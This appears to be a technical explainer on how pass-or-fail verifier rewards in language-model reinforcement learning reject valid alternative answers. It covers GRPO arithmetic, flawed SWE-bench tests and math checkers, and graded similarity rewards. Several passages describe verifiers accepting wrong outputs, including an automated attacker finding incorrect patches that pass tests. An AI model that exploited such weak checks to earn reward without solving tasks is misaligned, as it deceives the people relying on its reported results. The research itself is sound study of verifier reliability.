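# Pass-or-fail rewards that reject valid alternative solutions, and graded similarity rewards as a remedy

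## Tasks with many correct answers and how they are scored

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. When answers can be checked, as in mathematics or programming, the score, called the reward, is usually 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. On tasks with several correct answers, the check behind this pass-or-fail (or binary) reward often accepts only one or some of them, and training then steers the model away from the rest. One proposed remedy is a graded similarity reward, which scores answers on a continuous scale by how closely they resemble a recorded correct answer.

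Pass-or-fail rewards can easily reject correct answers in function calling, where a model responds to a request by writing a structured command for an outside program, with a function's name and values for its arguments. *STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training very small models for this task, gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain website runs the publishing software WordPress. The function `check_wordpress` takes the site's address and a `user_agent`, a label that identifies the browser or script to the site. The recorded answer includes both, but the model's call gave only the address. Ni and colleagues count the shorter call as functionally correct because the user agent has a default value, yet a pass-or-fail comparison with the recorded answer scores it 0. Swapping the two arguments would give a third version of the same call, because their order doesn't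 matter in JSON, the data format such calls use.

Their other example is less clear-cut. A user wants to know which brands are available for A4 label sheets. The recorded call has "A4", but the model wrote "a4". The difference is harmless only if the service receiving the call ignores capitalization, and comparing the two texts can't show whether it does.

A multi-solution task has more than one correct output. The recorded correct output is the reference answer, and any other correct output is a valid alternative. Bug fixing is a multi-solution task. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a model on fixes from GitHub in *SWE-RL* and found that its patches seldom matched the developers' because real patches are so diverse. Operating a computer through its screen is also a multi-solution task. *LiteGUI* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that a user can open a file by double-clicking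 it or by selecting it and pressing Enter. Chemists who plan a synthesis work backwards from a target molecule to starting materials. Several sets of starting materials may lead to the same target, but patent datasets usually record only one or a few, according to *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

### The training loop

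The algorithm behind most of this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, made it popular. One round goes like this:

1. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, say the WordPress request together with a list of available functions.
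2. The policy writes a group of complete outputs for that prompt. "Policy" is the name for the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs, and each complete output is a rollout. The policy picks its words partly at random, so the rollouts differ. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 per question, *DeepSeekMath* 64, and *STAR* 8.
3. A verifier decides the reward for each rollout. The verifier may be a short program, a test suite or another model.
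4. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. An update to the model's parameters makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. The next round starts from the updated policy.

The advantage of rollout i in a group of G is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the policy writes four calls for the WordPress request. Two include the user agent and match the reference answer, one leaves the user agent out, and one has the wrong website. An exact comparison gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, every reward lies 0.5 away from it, and so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages come out at +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes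 the standard deviation would give ±0.87, with the same signs.)

A reward of 0 therefore makes a rollout less likely whenever another rollout in the group earns 1, because subtracting the group's mean reward turns the 0 into a negative advantage. In the example, this penalty is equally strong for the call that would have answered the user's question and the call that inspects the wrong site. In the version of GRPO that scores only the finished output, every token (word or word fragment) in a rollout receives the same advantage. The penalty therefore also lowers the probability of the correct function name and address in the rejected call, even while the two accepted calls raise the probability of those same tokens.

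When all four rollouts earn the same reward, whether 0 or 1, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that round.

GRPO takes less compute than its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, which needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. It also limits the size of each step by clipping the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, and it penalizes the policy for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model. Neither the clipping nor the penalty changes the sign of an advantage, so neither turns a wrongly rejected answer into a rewarded one.

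### Three kinds of pass-or-fail check

"Pass-or-fail" describes only the values that a reward can take. What the verifier checks greatly affects how many valid alternatives it accepts.

The strictest check is an exact match to one reference answer. *R2IF* (2026), a training method for function calling, has a correctness term that pays 1 only if the model's list of calls, names and arguments together, equals the reference list. Under that rule the short WordPress call earns 0. (*R2IF* adds softer terms to its total reward, but gives the pass-or-fail part a weight of 3 so that they do not dominate.)

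A looser check tests whether the output is equivalent to the reference. *Physics-R1* (2026), which trains models on olympiad physics problems, accepts a number within 1% of the recorded one. For a formula, it subtracts the reference from the model's answer and uses SymPy, a computer algebra program, to check whether the difference simplifies to zero. The same answer can therefore pass in many forms. An equivalence check for function calls could fill in missing arguments with their defaults before comparing, so that the short WordPress call would also pass, but someone has to think of that rule and write it. No such rule helps the chemist, because the two sets of starting materials are different answers.

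The remaining option is to test what the output does. For programming problems, *DeepSeek-R1* runs the model's code against a set of test cases, and any program that produces the right results passes, even if it looks unlike other solutions. For chemistry, Lan and colleagues similarly give the proposed starting materials to a second model, which predicts the product of the reaction, and compare that product with the target. They use this prediction in place of a laboratory test, and note that a match does not establish that the reaction would work. Their reward also includes a term for matching the recorded reaction.

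Testing the behaviour of the WordPress request would require a service that could receive the call and return a reply to check. Ni and colleagues mention the difficulty of simulating realistic replies during training. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues note a similar problem with real software projects, where running the code takes substantial resources and a working environment often does not exist. Much of the reliance on reference answers comes from these practical limits, and it does not require believing that the reference is the only right answer.

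*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, classifies verifiers slightly differently. It groups exact and equivalence checks together as "answer checkers", keeps tests of behaviour separate, and adds a class for language models that judge a response against a reference. These models usually check for equivalence too, but without written rules.

All of these verifiers make two kinds of mistakes. A false negative is a correct output that the verifier rejects, as when a string comparison rejects "0.5" because the reference has "1/2". Verifiers also accept some incorrect outputs, called false positives, as when a test suite is too thin to catch a bug. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, in which an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests for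 28.5% of the tasks.

Written as probabilities, with r* for the reward the designer intends and r̃ for the reward the verifier gives, the rates are:

- false-negative rate: P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1)
- false-positive rate: P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0)

What counts as a false positive or a false negative depends on what the designer intends. If the designer wants sound reasoning as well as a correct answer, a correct answer reached through a mistake counts as a false positive.

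An average false-negative rate can also hide a type of valid solution that the verifier always rejects, which is the case that matters most for multi-solution tasks. Suppose that 95 of every 100 correct WordPress calls include the user agent, and the verifier rejects only the five that omit it. Its false-negative rate is only 5% overall, but 100% for the shorter calls.

### Where the complaint comes from

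Ni and colleagues make a recent version of this complaint in the introduction to *STAR* (February 2026). They write that for multi-solution problems such as function calling, pass-or-fail rewards "can excessively penalize valid, alternative solutions" and so hinder learning. They cite "Wei et al., 2025" for support.

The citation in *STAR* is to *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025), whose first author is Chenxing Wei, and not to *SWE-RL* (2025), whose first author is Yuxiang Wei. *ReDit* addresses a different problem. It tracks the size of training updates during GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, and finds that they shrink to almost nothing when most rollouts in a batch earn identical rewards and jump when a few outputs flip from wrong to right. To remedy this, it adds zero-mean random noise to every reward. The noise doesn't help valid alternatives, because a correct answer that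 the verifier scores 0 still scores 0 on average. Wei, Yu and colleagues do not dispute the accuracy of the original rewards.

*SWE-RL* supports the complaint about pass-or-fail rewards more than it supports graded similarity rewards as a remedy. In a run with an exact-match reward, the average reward was still close to zero when training ended, because the model hardly ever reproduced a developer's patch exactly. But Wei, Duchenne and colleagues list as a limitation that their similarity reward, which compares the text of two patches, may discourage the model from exploring fixes that work equally well but look different.

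Wu and colleagues raised the same objection about on-screen actions in May 2026, arguing that a reward tied to a single recorded action may penalise other actions that would also have moved the task forward. Because two groups found this problem in different tasks, it is less likely to be specific to function-calling datasets.

The objection is much older than GRPO, though. *Seq2SQL* (2017), a system that turned questions into database queries, addressed it for query conditions. Swapping two conditions doesn't change the result, but a model trained to imitate one recorded query is penalised for using the other order. In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (2018), Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues called the general problem "program aliasing" and illustrated it with two short programs in Karel, a teaching language. One repeats its steps four times, the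 other repeats them as long as it finds no marker on the ground, and both turn the given starting grid into the required final one. A model trained to imitate the first program is penalised for producing the second.

Both of these older papers used reinforcement learning to solve the problem. *Seq2SQL* ran the query and rewarded a correct result, while Bunel and colleagues rewarded any program consistent with the examples. By 2026, reinforcement learning was drawing the same complaint, because the reward in function calling and similar tasks had gone back to comparing outputs with one recorded answer. This history suggests that relying on a single reference contributes more to the problem than having only two reward values. A pass-or-fail reward can accept every valid alternative if it tests behaviour, whereas a graded reward that measures distance from one reference still favours that reference.

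### Rejected answers and abandoned answers

A valid alternative can also disappear from a model's output even when the verifier always accepts it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this can happen in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, which has no penalty for drifting from the original model. A policy's expected pass-or-fail reward is the probability that its output is accepted. Every policy that produces only accepted outputs therefore has an expected reward of exactly 1, whether it produces all of them or repeats just one. If the WordPress verifier were repaired to accept the call with or without the user agent, a policy that always included the user agent would get the same reward as one that alternated between the two forms, so the reward would not prevent the shorter form from disappearing.

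In both failures, the model stops giving a correct answer that it used to give. Scoring the missing answer with the verifier shows which failure has occurred. If the score is 0, the verifier is producing a false negative and needs to be improved. If the score is 1, the policy has narrowed, and making the verifier more accurate will not widen it again.

Ni and colleagues report that their similarity reward gives the short WordPress call 0.5 and a call identical to the reference 1. The short call earns more than it did under the pass-or-fail check, but a model still has to write the long one to get the full reward. Ni and colleagues conflate partial credit for valid alternatives with full credit when they say the reward guides the model towards "a diverse set of valid solutions".

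## How pass-or-fail checks reject correct answers

The short WordPress call scored 0 because the dataset recorded only one correct call for a request that has several. Correct answers also fail because of their notation or wording, because the check covers details that the prompt left out, or because the reference answer is wrong. Researchers have measured all of these causes, mostly in mathematics and programming, but in different ways. Some report the share of correct answers that a checker rejects, while others report the share of problems with at least one unfair test.

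### One recorded answer for many

A check that runs the model's program can still depend on a single reference answer. Suppose a programming contest asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to 10, and the list is 1, 4, 6, 9. Both "4 6" and "1 9" are right, but a test that stores "4 6" as the expected output fails every program that prints "1 9".

The tests in CodeContests, a collection of programming contest problems, reject some correct solutions. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a paper on sampling many answers from a model, ran the tests on solutions that the collection lists as correct. Of the 122 problems with such solutions in Python, 35 (29%) had listed solutions that failed. Some of these failures come from invalid test inputs rather than from multiple valid outputs. Many of the tests were made by automatically altering earlier ones, and some altered inputs break the problem's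 rules, for instance by supplying a zero where the problem promises a positive number. Correct programs may then disagree, and there is no right output to compare them with.

The usual remedy is a checker, a small program that judges an output by the rules of the problem. For the number pairs, it would confirm that both numbers are in the list and add up to 10. In *CodeContests+* (2025), a language model reads each problem, decides whether it has several valid answers, and writes a checker if it does. Pass-or-fail checks against recorded screen actions or chemical syntheses also reject correct answers, but these outputs are much harder to judge with a short program.

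### Notation, format and language

Even when a question has only one answer, there are usually several ways to write it. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a programming task that requires dividing one number by another with an error of at most 0.001. A model's program printed the result to ten decimal places. It passed all the official tests but failed those in TACO, a collection of programming problems, because TACO compares the printed text with the reference text and the two had different numbers of digits.

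Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often rule-based checkers reject correct answers in mathematics. They took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the reference. Human annotators agreed closely with these labels on a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the answers of one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and computed each checker's recall, the share of correct answers it accepts (1 minus the false-negative rate).

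Averaged over the four datasets, the share of correct answers that the checkers rejected ranged from 7% for Math-Verify, a checker from Hugging Face, to 14% for the simplest checker, which mostly matches text. In one rejected answer, the model gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. In another, it wrote out n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference had "n choose 4" in binomial notation.

Recall was far lower on a dataset of general science questions covering fields such as physics and finance. The three checkers scored 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58, so even the best rejected 42% of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite both ranges in their October 2026 survey to show how rule-based checkers have performed. The figures all come from one model's answers, and recall depends on the model. In mathematics, Huang and colleagues found lower recall on stronger models' answers. They attribute this to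 problems that only those models can solve and whose answers are harder to check. A rejection rate measured before training may therefore understate the rate at the end of training.

The kind of question seems to matter more than the choice of checker. Math-Verify had a recall of 0.93 in mathematics but 0.47 in science. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested a checker built on the same software on 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and the checker accepted 22.2% of them. Lists and free text caused the most trouble. Multiple-choice questions also produced false negatives, because some answers gave the text of the right option instead of its letter.

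All of these figures depend on a language model to decide which answers are correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rewritten answer that a checker rejects is therefore a false negative. Xin applied the method to 4,990 reference answers and four checkers, two of which were the same library with different settings.

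| Checker | Rewrites scored | Accepted | What happened to the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text normalizer from the DeepSeekMath line of code | 28,570 | 95.2% | Rejected |
| Three-stage checker (text, then number, then algebra) | 31,266 | 87.3% | No verdict |
| Math-Verify, default settings for LaTeX (mathematical markup) | 31,266 | 79.9% | Rejected |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | Rejected |

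Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, so the number of rewrites varies by checker. This may account for some of the spread from 53.8% to 95.2%, which both Xin and the survey describe as results on identical inputs. Unlike the others, the three-stage checker was right whenever it returned a verdict, but it couldn't process the other 12.7% of inputs. Whether a rollout loses its reward after such a crash depends on how the training program handles the crash.

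The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs of reference and rewrite, so a researcher who reports using Math-Verify without giving the settings omits a detail that could decide about half of such cases. Under the default settings, trivial differences in spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the rejections. For example, adding a full stop to an expression that passed could make it fail.

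These percentages don't estimate how many correct answers a model would lose, because models don't produce all of Xin's rewrites equally often. For example, a checker that mishandles full stops does little harm to a model that rarely adds them. This probably explains why Math-Verify did better on the real answers Huang and colleagues collected than on Xin's rewrites.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38.5% of the answers another mathematics checker rejected were correct. It identifies natural language in the answer or the reference as the leading cause of these errors, ahead of formatting and notation.

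A language model used as a judge can also reject a correct answer because of its wording, although it should cope with wording better. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating verifiers, examined the judge for MCP-Atlas, a set of 500 tasks in which the judge compares an answer with a list of factual claims. The judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference on 47 tasks. Wording may not explain all 47, because the judge also left at least one claim unconfirmed on 25 tasks when the answer was the reference itself. On 72 tasks, it gave different verdicts when it scored the same input twice.

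### Details the prompt never stated

Tests of behaviour should accept any program that works. Many coding tasks, however, take their tests from the history of real software projects. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request on GitHub) with the tests that developers added alongside their fix. The model sees the issue and the code but not the tests. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the issue often mentions less than the tests check. The issue dates from before the fix, whereas whoever wrote the tests already had the fix and usually wrote them to stop the bug from coming back.

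SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such tasks, was meant to have few unfair tests. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept only those that seemed sound. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review of the 138 tasks (27.6%) that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

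They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems, which works out at 82. OpenAI divides the flaws into three groups:

- Narrow tests, in 35.5% of the audited problems, insist on a particular way of writing the fix.
- Wide tests, in 18.8%, check for functions that the problem description doesn't mention.
- Miscellaneous flaws make up the remaining 5.1%.

OpenAI says that at least 59.4% of the audited problems have tests that reject working submissions, but the two groups that clearly fit this description add up to 54.3%.

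Its example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A fix that does the same work under another name fails with an import error before the tests can check its behavior. The example of a wide test comes from the algebra program SymPy, whose developers fixed three bugs in one function at once. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three, so models often fix the described bug and still fail.

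The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, and unfair tests are one cause of that trouble. If the other 362 problems had no flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 in 500, or about 16%. The true rate could be higher, because a problem that o3 always solves may still have a test that rejects some other valid fix. Neither figure is the chance that a correct rollout loses its reward during training, because the audit counted problems rather than answers, and a flawed test might reject nearly every correct fix or only an unusual one.

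OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because of an audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers reviewing in parallel found 249 (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

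That 30% covers four kinds of fault, some of which produce false positives, so it is not a false-negative rate. Overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, which are new names for narrow and wide tests, produce false negatives. Low-coverage tests produce false positives because they let incomplete fixes pass. Misleading prompts are harder to classify. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asks for one space where the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. That failure is a false negative if the prompt defines what is correct, but not if the developers wanted two spaces and the prompt was wrong.

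The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. Subtracting these from the two totals leaves roughly 23% to 25% of tasks with some other main fault, usually one that can fail a correct answer. Outsiders can't refine this estimate because OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

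Training data appears to be no cleaner than the benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks made for training. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read every condition in the tests that a fix has to satisfy. When either suspected that a condition was unfair, both wrote a fix that followed the issue but differed from the developers' version on that point, and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if its tests rejected such a fix and the model that wrote it still considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. (Where the models disagreed, they usually reviewed each other's fixes and debated the case.)

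By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a test that rejects a correct fix. About half of the flawed tasks tested behaviour that isn't requested in the issue. Tests for unspecified function names or interfaces, exact strings, and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth. In one task from the data library pandas, developers must phase out a certain kind of input. The task gives no wording for the warning to users, but the hidden test requires the original developers' sentence word for word. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four of the others failed only because their wording was different.

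The 55% is probably somewhat high. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect conditions without seeing the verdicts, and in 33 cases they agreed that neither the issue nor the code settled the point. The evidence that the missing details caused the failures is better. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the issue, an untrained 9-billion-parameter model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. On one task, a single added sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven. The number did not change on tasks they left alone.

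In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the model never solved were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. OpenAI chose problems that o3 struggled with, which would have raised the rate of flawed tasks it found in the same way.

Liu and colleagues audited a larger pool of 17,861 training tasks and found that a smaller share had unfair tests. In 1,233 tasks (6.9%), the tests covered behaviour that the issue never mentions, and in another 4,028 the tests were too strict or checked the wrong thing. Together these make up less than 30% of the pool. But the audit checked each task for faults in a fixed order and stopped at the first one found. Overly loose tests came before unstated requirements in that order, so a task with both faults counts only as loose.

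### Wrong and incomplete references

Sometimes the reference itself is wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, describes a case from the software project flipt. Its developers had written the operator "is not one of" so that it did the same thing as "is one of". They later fixed this, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and requires the answer "false". The test therefore rejects a correct program, which is a false negative, and accepts the original bug, which is a false positive.

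In the pool that Liu and colleagues audited, the developers' own patch did not fix the issue in 926 tasks, or 5.2%. Gupta and Joshi collect higher figures from other datasets. In HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions are wrong, and annotators made errors in 62% of a sample of questions paired with database queries. A reference can also be correct but incomplete. In one study they cite, researchers led by Zhu gathered a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately false labels, but 16.4% of them were right because the references were incomplete or the equivalence check missed a match.

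The recall figures for mathematics don't include correct answers rejected because the reference answer was wrong. GPT-4o labelled an answer correct if it matched the reference, so when the reference was wrong, a correct answer was labelled wrong and its rejection was counted as proper. Xin's rewrites also start from the reference. Both methods test how well a checker compares two answers, on the assumption that the reference is correct.

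### Why some checks accept too much

An answer checker starts with one acceptable answer, and its programmer adds rules to accept others. A correct answer in a form the programmer didn't think of scores 0. A test suite accepts any program that doesn't fail a test, so a program scores 1 if its only mistakes are ones the suite's author didn't think of. This is why rule-based checkers in mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer (over 98% of what the three checkers accepted was correct), while test suites often do. A suite can make both kinds of error if some of its tests work like an answer checker. For example, a test that requires a function named `get_annotation` rejects correct programs that use another name, even if the rest of the suite misses real mistakes.

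False positives are common in the same datasets that produce the false negatives. Liu and colleagues found that the tests for 30.0% of their tasks accepted a plausible but wrong patch. Zhang and colleagues found that at least 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong, on SWE-Gym tasks that had passed the audit for unfair tests. In the LessWrong audit of SWE-bench Pro, overly lenient tests were the most common fault. OpenAI's filter used records of failed attempts to choose tasks for review, which would tend to turn up strict tests, whereas the LessWrong author picked tasks at random.

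However, the type of verifier doesn't determine whether it more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. Xin's three-stage checker accepts any number within one part in 10,000 of the reference. If the answer to a counting problem is 10,000, it also accepts 10,001, and it accepted every off-by-one answer of that size or larger that it checked. Models used as verifiers also differ in which error they make more often. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, and another, tested on different data, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They conclude that the more common error depends on what the verifier checks and who built it.

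Adding tests to catch wrong patches can easily make a test suite reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote new tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected even the reference patch. SWE-ABS, a system that adds harder tests to SWE-bench Verified, had a milder version of this problem. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), its developers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests tied to details of the reference patch, which the system had used to write them. The developers revised or removed those tests before their main evaluation.

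Loosening tests risks the opposite error, accepting incorrect patches. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a method that relaxes a suspect test and regrades the patches that had failed it. A weaker test passes more patches whether or not the original was unfair, so the method includes a control in which a model is told that reviewers found nothing wrong with a test and has to loosen it anyway. The creators of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, tried to avoid unfair tests by hand-writing tests that accept any working implementation. *Veritas* removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patches, and on 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of the resulting incomplete patches still got full marks.

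## What wrongful rejection does to training

What a model learns from a wrongful 0 depends on the other rollouts in the group.

### One update in numbers

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for one prompt. Four are correct, but only one of them matches the reference answer. An exact-match verifier gives that rollout a reward of 1 and the other seven a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the matching rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65, and each of the others, including the three correct ones, gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38.

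| Rollouts | Advantage with exact match | Advantage with a perfect verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 correct, matches the reference | +2.65 | +1 |
| 3 correct, differ from the reference | −0.38 | +1 |
| 4 wrong | −0.38 | −1 |

Like the short WordPress call, the three valid alternatives get the same penalty as the wrong answers.

Suppose a toy policy is a table with one adjustable score for each of these eight outputs, which all start at a probability of 12.5%. After one gradient step with a learning rate of 1, the match rises to 17.3% and every other output falls to 11.8%. The chance of a correct answer rises from 50% to 52.7%, even though the three alternatives together fall from 37.5% to 35.5%. With a perfect verifier, it would rise to 56.2%. Someone watching only the accuracy would see slow progress and miss that three correct answers were becoming less likely.

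In a language model, training that makes the matching solution more likely may also make an alternative more likely if the two share most of their tokens. But the penalty for each rejected rollout also grows during training, as more rollouts match. If k of the eight rollouts match, each rejected one has an advantage of −√(k / (8 − k)), which is −0.38 when one rollout matches, −1 when four do, and −2.65 when seven do. A valid alternative that has become rare therefore receives the largest penalty each time it appears.

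### Groups that teach nothing

The model learns nothing from an empty group, one in which no rollout matches the reference. Suppose each group has eight rollouts, and each rollout has a 5% chance of matching. The chance that all eight miss is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so about two thirds of the groups are empty. This can happen even if half of the model's answers are correct, in which case a perfect verifier would give all zeros in only 0.4% of groups.

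These groups waste the compute used to generate and score them, but they don't make the model less likely to produce the alternatives. Larger groups waste less because the share of empty groups falls to 44% with the 16 rollouts per group in *DeepSeek-R1* and to 4% with the 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

Xu and colleagues measured wrongful rejection in *TinyV*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 hard mathematics questions, with eight rollouts per question and a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier, then had language models regrade the rollouts. Early in training, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the questions. After regrading, that figure fell to 35%. So on 15% of the questions, the model had solved the problem at least once but got no credit. Losing these questions hurts training because a model can learn a lot from hard problems it solves only occasionally.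 The gap narrowed later in training.

### When errors fall at random

Most of the theory assumes that verifiers err at random. Every correct answer then has the same chance of rejection, whatever it looks like, and every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. Write FN for the false-negative rate and FP for the false-positive rate. A correct answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, so the gap between them is

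J = 1 − FN − FP

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has J = 0. Subtracting the group's mean leaves the gap in average reward between correct and wrong rollouts unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ rescales it. In a large group, the average advantage of a correct rollout therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this result, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) arrives at the same factor.

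In the group of eight above, the verifier rejected three of the four correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so FN is 0.75 and J is 0.25. The gap is 0.25 / 0.331 = 0.76, compared with 1 / 0.5 = 2 for a perfect verifier. The gap shrinks proportionally less than J does because σ shrinks too.

As long as J is positive, the average update favours correct answers. False negatives alone can't make J negative; at worst, they reduce it to 0, when the verifier rejects everything. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors slow learning but don't change the accuracy the model eventually reaches.

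Rad and colleagues tested this on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model that solved about 13% of them before training. After 1,410 steps with accurate rewards, the model solved 20.8%. It reached 16.0% when they rejected 70% of correct programs at random, and 14.6% when they accepted 70% of wrong programs, which gives the same J of 0.3. Accuracy was still rising in the runs with positive J, which is consistent with a delay, but they acknowledge that the runs were too short to show the final accuracy.

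Low rates of random rejection do little harm. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered a small model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 48.4% to 47.8%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Even among random errors, though, the rate doesn't settle everything. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and inverted 10% of the test results. When they inverted the results of single rollouts, the best validation score was 0.864. When they inverted whole groups at once, it was 0.891, close to the 0.900 they got with accurate results. An inverted group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, but intact groups are nine times as common and outweigh it. (The score for single rollouts comes from only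 two runs.)

### Why rejected alternatives are a different case

Plesner and colleagues draw new verifier errors each time a prompt comes up, and they note that their experiments don't model a verifier that keeps making the same errors. With new errors each time, a correct answer that fails in one round may well pass in the next. Over many rounds, all four correct answers in the example would earn the same average advantage, about +0.38.

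A reference answer stays the same from round to round, so in the example the match gets +2.65 and the alternatives get −0.38 every time the model produces that group. In both cases, the false-negative rate is 75%, J is 0.25, and the average advantage of a correct answer is +0.38. J compares correct answers with wrong ones on average, so it can't show that one correct answer is gaining at the expense of the other three.

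*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on the question and the output. A model can learn to avoid a systematic rejection because features of the output predict it. Rejecting every answer that differs from the reference is systematic.

Ordinary checkers don't err independently either. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a checker's failures within groups of eight rollouts had a correlation of 0.53, where independent errors would give about 0. Some of that correlation may only reflect how hard each question was.

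### Rejections that a model learned to avoid

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic rejection on addition and subtraction of a few decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could always tell whether an answer was right. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and four rollouts per question. With a perfect verifier, the share of correct answers during training rose from roughly 20% to 90%.

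They then made the verifier reject correct answers based on whether the answer contained the marker that opens a displayed equation in LaTeX, which the models often wrote when training with a perfect verifier. One version rejected correct answers that contained the marker, and another rejected those that didn't. For comparison, they also rejected correct answers at random. The table gives each trained model's accuracy on 500 new questions.

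| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers with the marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |

Three of the four format runs ended within about half a point of the run with the perfect verifier. Egashira and colleagues explain that the model first unlearns the format that triggers the rejections and then gets a valid training signal, so it learns later but nearly as much. The fourth run, OLMo3-7B with the second rule, finished 9 points lower. It may have started learning too late to catch up, since the learning rate shrinks towards the end of the schedule, but the published results aren't enough to confirm this.

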